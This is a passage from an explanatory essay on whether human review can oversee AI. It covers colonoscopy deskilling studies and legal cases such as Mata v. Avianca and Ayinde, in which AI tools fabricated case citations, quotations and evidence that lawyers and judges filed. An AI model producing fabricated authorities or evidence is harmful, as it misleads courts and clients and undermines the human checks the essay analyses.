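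Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability, and probably easier to reverse, but the result would be the same for a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can attend to others, such as making sure they have seen every fold of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors improved at anything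 else. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń's group said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

#### A Norwegian test

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

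| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, so Pedersen and colleagues report no lasting loss or gain of skill. But the study could have missed a fairly large effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a true rate after AI between about 23 and 31 percent, and a drop to 23 percent would be nearly as big as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which might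 have hidden some loss.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but wear off once the AI is gone, which would reconcile the results. Even a temporary effect would be a concern for oversight, because people who supervise an AI have to notice its mistakes, or take over when it breaks down, while they are still used to working with it. That makes their situation closer to the Polish doctors'.

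Two other studies give some reassurance. In one by Okumura and colleagues, as described by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI held steady over three years, and the doctors who already found the most adenomas kept improving. In the other, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, though the study compared only six doctors. Deskilling from AI is plausible but far from established. All this evidence comes from one procedure, in which doctors look for growths on a screen, and it may have little bearing on skills such as diagnosis or legal reasoning.

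### How lost skill would weaken oversight

A hospital could fail to notice deskilling for years if it only checked how well its doctors did with AI. Suppose an AI tool finds 90 of every 100 growths and a doctor working alone finds 70, and that her misses are unrelated to the tool's. She catches 7 of the 10 growths the tool misses, so together they find 97. After some years of relying on the tool, she finds only 40 on her own, but together they still find 94.

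She now catches only 4 of the 10 growths that the tool misses, down from 7, so she has lost almost half her value as a check on it. Yet the combined detection rate has dropped only from 97 to 94 percent, which would be easy to put down to chance. The better the tool is, the less her decline shows in the combined rate. If the tool stops working, the hospital's detection rate falls to 40 percent, when it would once have fallen to 70. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that she still searches for herself and doesn't just follow the tool's marks.)

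This is the best argument for van de Sande and colleagues' proposal that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. They also recommend scheduled practice without AI, in routine work or simulation, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov ask for similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps.

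Switching the AI off some of the time may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills, however. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, this much unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors also learned what they had missed, for example by examining recorded colonoscopies in which experts had already found every growth. No trial yet seems to show what kind of practice preserves skill, or how much of it doctors need.

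Practising without AI can also put patients at risk. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not. At those rates, eight of every 100 patients examined without AI would leave with an adenoma that it might have helped to find. The true number may be lower, since several studies of everyday practice, including one at Zhou's hospital, found no benefit from AI. With scans, a hospital can avoid this problem by having radiologists read some of them before seeing the AI's marks, so that patients still benefit from both the radiologist's reading and the AI's.

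### What better AI changes

As AI improves, the first standard becomes easier to meet. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it outperformed them, and the 2026 update found the same for generative AI. The second standard becomes harder to meet, because people have to recognise the few cases in which a system that usually outperforms them is wrong.

In some areas of medicine, AI already outperforms physicians by a wide margin. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with several AI systems on about 150 written primary care cases. Physicians scored 67 out of 100 for choosing which tests to do and 61 for the initial treatment. Opus, a general-purpose model, scored 90 and 87. Assessors rated 21 percent of the physicians' cases poor or very poor, compared with 5 percent for Opus. If the pattern in the meta-analyses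 holds, giving a physician the final say on cases like these would usually produce worse results than the AI alone.

Wilson and colleagues conclude from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This goes too far, because the losses are relative to the AI alone, and people can fall further behind the AI while still improving. Suppose a new model raises the AI's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 73 to 90 percent, and the accuracy of people using it from 69 to 80 percent. Those people would be 10 points behind the AI instead of 4, but they would spot fake reviews much more accurately than before.

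As AI's lead over experts grows, the case for keeping an expert involved depends more on other reasons, such as her ability to take over when the system fails, if she has kept that skill. It will be harder to justify having her redo an entire task that the AI does better, and it will make more sense to divide the work, as in the MASAI trial, where a second radiologist read only the riskiest mammograms.

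Published trials can't settle for long how doctors and AI should divide the work, because AI models change much faster than trials are completed. MASAI, for example, enrolled its last participants in 2022 and reported its final results in 2026. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors and its current AI work well together would have to test them itself, on a few hundred past cases in which the right answer is known. It would need to test the doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together, and repeat the test whenever the model changed substantially. Comparing the doctors' unaided scores across rounds would also show whether they were losing skill.

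## Legal practice as a test of both assurances

Legal practice produces evidence about human review that hospitals rarely can. When a lawyer files a document in court, an opponent with a strong incentive to find mistakes reads it, and a judge who finds a serious one often describes it in a public decision. Lawyers have much of what defenders of oversight say a reviewer needs. They have years of training and the authority to reject any draft, they can lose their licences for careless work, and they had a duty to check their filings long before they used AI. If lawyers still let an AI's errors through, there is little reason to expect better from a recruiter who has taken a one-hour online course.

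Professional rules govern most of the AI tools that lawyers use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act's justice category covers systems that assist a judicial authority. The category also covers similar systems for arbitration and other alternative dispute resolution, but not the software that lawyers use for their own filings.

### What lawyers have to verify

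The American Bar Association's (ABA) Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. These include competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and candour towards courts. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's model. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, or draw on the expertise of someone who does. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task.

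For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has compared the summaries with the documents for a smaller set and found them accurate. Suppose she checks a random 30 of 300 contracts and finds no mistakes. If 27 of the 300 summaries were wrong, a check of that size would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. That risk may be acceptable for a rough inventory, but not for a client who is about to buy a company and needs to know whether its largest customer can cancel its contract.

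The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting one, the lawyer must review both the AI's citations and its analysis, correct any misstatements of law or fact, and add any missing controlling authority (decisions that bind the court).

That last requirement is the hardest to meet. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a draft doesn't show a reader what is missing from it. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but to discover that the AI overlooked a case, she has to redo the research. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, also argues that lawyers can't match their checking to the risk unless they know how often a tool fails at a task, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. Hardly anyone has measured the last two for legal work, so *h*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, is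 unknown for lawyers.

New York's courts adopted a policy in March 2026 that permits AI in filings and offers judges a model rule. If a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files a document must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material. Their signature certifies that the review took place. The rule applies equally to people without a lawyer, who are the least able to comply.

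#### Ayinde

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two unrelated cases. In one, a very junior barrister had cited five fictitious cases in a claim against a London council. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), the solicitors called them "minor citation errors", and the first judge could not establish whether AI was responsible. In the other, a solicitor suing a bank had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Eighteen of the 45 citations in that case were to decisions that did not exist.

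The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before relying on them. They have the same duty when they rely on someone else's research, whether it comes from a trainee or a client. A lawyer can therefore comply without knowing whether AI wrote a document, which seems sensible because she often won't know.

Neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings. But as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports, the judges told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties. In future cases the court expects to ask whether they have done so. This should make it harder to turn the most junior lawyer into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Even so, a lawyer who cites a fictitious case has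 a much weaker excuse than the driver of a self-driving car, since she had days to do a check that takes minutes.

### Mata and the cases that followed

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. Two New York lawyers, representing a passenger in an injury suit against the airline Avianca, filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. One lawyer had researched the brief with ChatGPT and had asked it whether one of the cases was real. The other signed the brief without reading the cases. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of cases like this one, they stood by the citations when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

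Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. ChatGPT was far weaker then, so the case is weak evidence of how often AI makes things up now, but it is more useful as evidence about human review. Two lawyers were responsible for checking ChatGPT's output before it reached the court, and either could have exposed the fake cases by searching for them in a legal database.

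Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started his database in 2025. It contained 712 decisions by late December of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves.

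The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in a little over half of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. If all these numbers count decisions by date, Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older ones near the end of 2025 or later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, but it would take many late additions to eliminate the whole decline.

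#### Sanctions

Some penalties are now much heavier than in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a lawyer's case, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case this way can punish the client along with the lawyer. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports a fine and a referral to the state bar.

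The fabrications include evidence as well as citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in the appeal of a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Finding that error required comparing the brief with the trial record, because a search of case law would not have caught it.

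Citations to real cases can mislead as much as citations to invented ones. In a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, opposing lawyers complained in January 2026 that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer had used AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that when he corrected it, he removed the quotation marks but left in the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, which had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 people. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

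Williams describes another firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. The two cases don't show that training and policies are useless, because nobody hears about the lawyers who followed them. But an auditor who only checked that these measures existed would have approved both firms.

#### What the count leaves out

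A case reaches Charlotin's database only after the AI has produced an error, the person filing the document has missed or ignored it, and a judge has written about it. If AI tools fabricated 20,000 citations in a year and lawyers caught 95 percent, 1,000 would reach a court. If the tools fabricated 2,000 and lawyers caught half, 1,000 would still reach a court. The count would look the same even though the lawyers in the first example were far better reviewers.

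Nobody knows how many filings involve AI either. The 1,390 cases logged so far would be nearly 3 percent of AI-assisted filings if there were 50,000 in 2026, and about 0.03 percent if there were 5 million. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1 percent as AI-written in 2023 and about 18 percent in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, and it can't detect whether a lawyer checked the text. But if use has grown anywhere near that fast, the risk per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen more than the raw count suggests.

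Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* has 100 entries, including suspected and disputed cases. Of these, 64 percent involve people or companies without a lawyer and 18 percent involve lawyers or their teams. Lee warns that these shares don't establish who makes errors more often.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That seems fair for fabricated citations, but it can't be extended to missing authorities or weak arguments, which judges have much less reason to connect with AI.

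### Rulings that judges withdrew

Judges make the same mistakes, and nobody above them checks a ruling before it takes effect. In July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes. The original order had named parties unconnected to the case.

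Both judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI system, to help draft the order. According to the judges, the drafts had gone out before the usual review. This is a familiar excuse for a failure of oversight, but it also shows that someone could issue a federal court's ruling without completing review procedures that might well have caught the errors.

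Errors in a lawyer's draft can also end up in a judgment. In Georgia, a trial judge in a divorce case signed an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared. An appeals court threw out the order in June 2025 because it relied on two cases that apparently did not exist. The court suspected that AI was the source.

No reliable count of withdrawn rulings exists, and these three were discovered because the losing side's lawyers checked the citations. Meanwhile, AI is becoming a routine part of judges' work. In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60 percent of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30 percent used AI for legal research. Avery (2026) observes in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* that judges now openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions.

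Courts disagree about how much judges should be allowed to use AI. An advisory committee of New York's courts says that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The High Court of Kerala, in India, went further in July 2025 and barred its district judges from using generative AI for decisions or legal reasoning. New York's distinction is harder to enforce, because judges often discover weaknesses in their reasoning when they try to write it down, and a judge who only edits a fluent AI draft may miss them.

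### Trials with law students

Controlled trials can show whether AI helps lawyers on balance, which court decisions can't because they record only failures. However, nearly all the participants in these trials have been students. The first trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), randomly assigned law students to complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

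A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested newer tools in 2025. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, led it with Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the trial, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). They did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up real sources before it writes.

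LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent AI both clearly improved the quality of students' work on four of six tasks and helped them finish nearly all six faster. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but handed in some hallucinated material. Those using Vincent AI, which gives the model real sources, handed in only about as much hallucinated material as students without AI. Real sources therefore seem to have prevented fabrications that the students' own checking did not catch.

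#### Taking the AI away again

The trial most relevant to oversight came out in April 2026. Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota tested whether people who rely on AI early in a project understand the project less well later, when they have to work without AI. About 100 second- and third-year students worked through a set of legal materials, and some of the students used AI. The students then applied the law to a problem and revised their analysis.

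Using AI early on did not reduce law students' later understanding, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Students who had used AI even did better when they later worked without it. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says this surprised the researchers. He thinks AI had helped the students grasp the legal framework. Law360 reports an overall improvement of nearly 60 percent from using AI.

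The best students may have gained less. TaxProf Blog reports that AI tended to improve weak first drafts and worsen strong ones. Some of this pattern could arise without AI, because unusually high scores tend to be followed by slightly lower ones. But strong students may also have weakened their work by accepting average suggestions. A partner who uses AI to polish her best brief risks making it worse in the same way.

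These trials are good evidence that students do better with AI than without it. None of the published results compares students using AI with AI alone, so they don't show that the combination does better than AI would by itself. The 2026 trial also followed only one project, and a student could understand that project better but still become a weaker lawyer after five years of always starting from an AI draft.

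### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that lawyers often spend as much time checking AI's output as they save by using it. He measures AI's net value as the efficiency it adds minus the cost of verifying its output by hand. Because AI is unreliable and opaque, and lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, he expects every gain in efficiency to bring a matching increase in the need to verify.

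Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to research and write an argument that cites 12 cases, and AI can produce a draft in ten minutes. How much time she saves depends on what she checks. (The minutes are invented.)

| Step | Check that the cases exist | Also read them | Also look for missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a draft from the AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Look up 12 citations | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Read the relevant parts of 12 cases | – | 120 | 120 |
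| Search for cases the AI missed | – | – | 60 |
| Edit and check the facts | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total minutes** | **52** | **172** | **232** |
| **Saved, out of 240** | **188** | **68** | **8** |

The lawyer in the last column does what Opinion 512 calls for before a court filing and saves eight minutes. The lawyer in the first column saves more than three hours and would have avoided the mistake in *Mata*, but she could still file a brief like the one in *Leiske*. She spends 180 fewer minutes than the lawyer in the last column, and neither the client nor the court can see that difference.

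Better tools can reduce some of these times. Hicks describes free software from the non-profit Free Law Project that checks AI's work against real court records. It might cut the 12 minutes to one. If the AI also links each statement to the passage it relies on, reading might take six minutes a case instead of ten. The careful lawyer would then need 173 minutes and save 67. The hour spent looking for missing cases is harder to shorten. She could ask an AI to do that search too, but a system that overlooked a case the first time may overlook it again.

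Yuvaraj relies on a study in which AI tools made for legal research gave false information between 17 and 33 percent of the time, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the same figures. The tools tested are now old, and Charlotin's explanation for the falling count suggests that newer ones fabricate less. A full check still takes just as long, because the lawyer doesn't know in advance which citation is wrong. But when errors are rarer, lawyers are more tempted to check less, and doing so is sometimes more reasonable.

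Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the argument a hypothesis, and a critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that it rests on no new data. The critic adds that firms use AI for particular parts of a file, so it can be useful even if it is no good for research. This seems right, because AI saves little time when most of the work is reading that a lawyer has to do anyway, but it can save a lot when most of the work is writing. For example, a lawyer drafting a contract from terms she has just negotiated already knows what it should contain.

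Verification probably does not have to grow along with efficiency, either. If next year's model writes the draft in two minutes instead of ten, the 12 cases to check will still be the same length. Yuvaraj argues that verification must grow because mistakes harm clients more as lawyers trust AI more, but that makes checking more important without making it slower.

The trials count against the strongest version of his claim, since students saved time on nearly all tasks even though they could check as much as they liked. But no student risked a fine or a client's case, and many may have checked about as much as the lawyer in the first column. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would make every participant verify to the standard of Opinion 512 and would record the time spent.

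### How junior lawyers learn to judge

The slow work Yuvaraj describes used to train junior lawyers. A junior lawyer who spent a day finding out whether a landlord could keep a deposit might have read twenty cases and used five. She learned from the other fifteen which facts make a case irrelevant, such as a different kind of tenancy. She also learned what a damaging email looks like by reviewing thousands of documents, and saw what she had failed to consider when a partner corrected her drafts. If an AI later cites a case about the wrong kind of tenancy, she has a reasonable chance of noticing.

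Lawyers without that background have more trouble. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to understand AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar questions well enough to evaluate them, and that juniors struggle most. This is compatible with the Minnesota trial, in which AI helped students understand a topic, because people can learn the law from a good explanation without gaining the independent knowledge they would need to recognise a bad one.

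Hicks reports that 96 percent of American summer associates in a survey, students who spend a summer at a firm before it hires them, had used AI on the job in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Some law schools are restricting AI, and Berkeley's now bars it for most coursework. A student there may learn to reason without AI before learning to work with it in a job where almost everyone has it, which could be a good order.

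Firms' preparations are uneven. In 2025 the American firm Ropes & Gray began letting first-year lawyers count up to 400 hours a year of AI training towards their target of 1,900 billable hours. That deals with the main obstacle, since juniors have little reason to spend time on training that doesn't count towards their target. But in a survey that Williams cites, nearly half of law-firm respondents had no AI policy, and most had received no training in generative AI.

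A firm could also use verification to train juniors. The 120 minutes of reading in the example is much the same work juniors did before, so a junior who checks an AI's draft still reads the cases. But she reads them with the AI's description in front of her, and she doesn't see the irrelevant cases she would have found by herself. The firm could have her write half a page on the main question before she opens the draft, then ask her to explain every difference. This would take perhaps an hour, and the client may reasonably refuse to pay for it.

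#### Hiring

There is little evidence yet that AI has reduced the hiring of junior lawyers. The payroll and survey studies that found fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI do not establish whether this is true of lawyers. Of the Americans who graduated from law school in 2024, 93.4 percent found work, the highest rate the National Association for Law Placement had recorded.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks because large firms choose most of their recruits about two years before they start work. They had picked many of the 2024 graduates in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If firms cut recruitment in 2026, the effect on new lawyers would mostly appear in 2028.

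If Yuvaraj is right that AI's work needs hours of human checking, firms will still need people to do that checking, and juniors are the cheapest lawyers they have. Firms may need fewer juniors if he is wrong, but clients will get cheaper advice. The worry that AI is too unreliable to save lawyers time and the worry that it will take most of their jobs therefore can't both be fully justified at once, although the first could be true now and the second in a few years.

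### The best case for lawyer review

A defender of lawyer review can reply that punishment works on lawyers, who, unlike software, can lose a licence or compensate a client. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) presents law as a field where checking survives because sanctions, malpractice claims and damaged reputations deter lawyers from skipping it. On this view, Charlotin's cases show the system working as it should. Courts caught the errors, named many of those responsible and penalised them, and the number of new cases is now falling.

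Deterrence weakens as AI improves, though. Suppose a full check costs a lawyer $900 of her time, and a serious error that comes to light would cost her $50,000 in fines and lost business. If the chance of such an error is 2 percent, skipping the check has an expected cost of $1,000, so even a selfish lawyer will check. If a better model cuts the chance to half a percent, the expected cost falls to $250 and she will not. To keep her checking, courts would have to raise fines until her total loss exceeded $180,000. Less checking may then be the right choice, but she would be basing it on her own losses and not her client's.

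Defenders can also point out that the opposing lawyer and the judge review a brief after a lawyer signs it. The opposing lawyer knows the dispute independently and is paid to find errors, and the judge reads both sides. In *Mata* and *Leiske*, opposing lawyers flagged the problems. This is close to the independent second check that hospitals and personnel departments have to build deliberately, since they have no opposing party to review, for example, a recruiter's ranked list.

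That protection is strongest for errors that hurt the other side. An opponent will readily expose a fictitious case, or cite a precedent that the AI left out because it favoured her client. She has no interest in pointing out an argument the AI missed that would have beaten her. American rules require her to disclose binding authority that she knows is directly against her client's position, if the other side hasn't disclosed it, but they don't require her to mention a persuasive decision from another state or a better way to present the facts.

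Much legal work also never reaches an opponent or a judge. If a lawyer uses AI to draft a will and it leaves out what should happen if a daughter dies before her father, nobody has a reason to notice until the family needs the clause. By then the lawyer may have retired, and no database will record the omission as an AI error. For work like this, the client depends almost entirely on what the lawyer did in the 180 minutes that nobody else could see.
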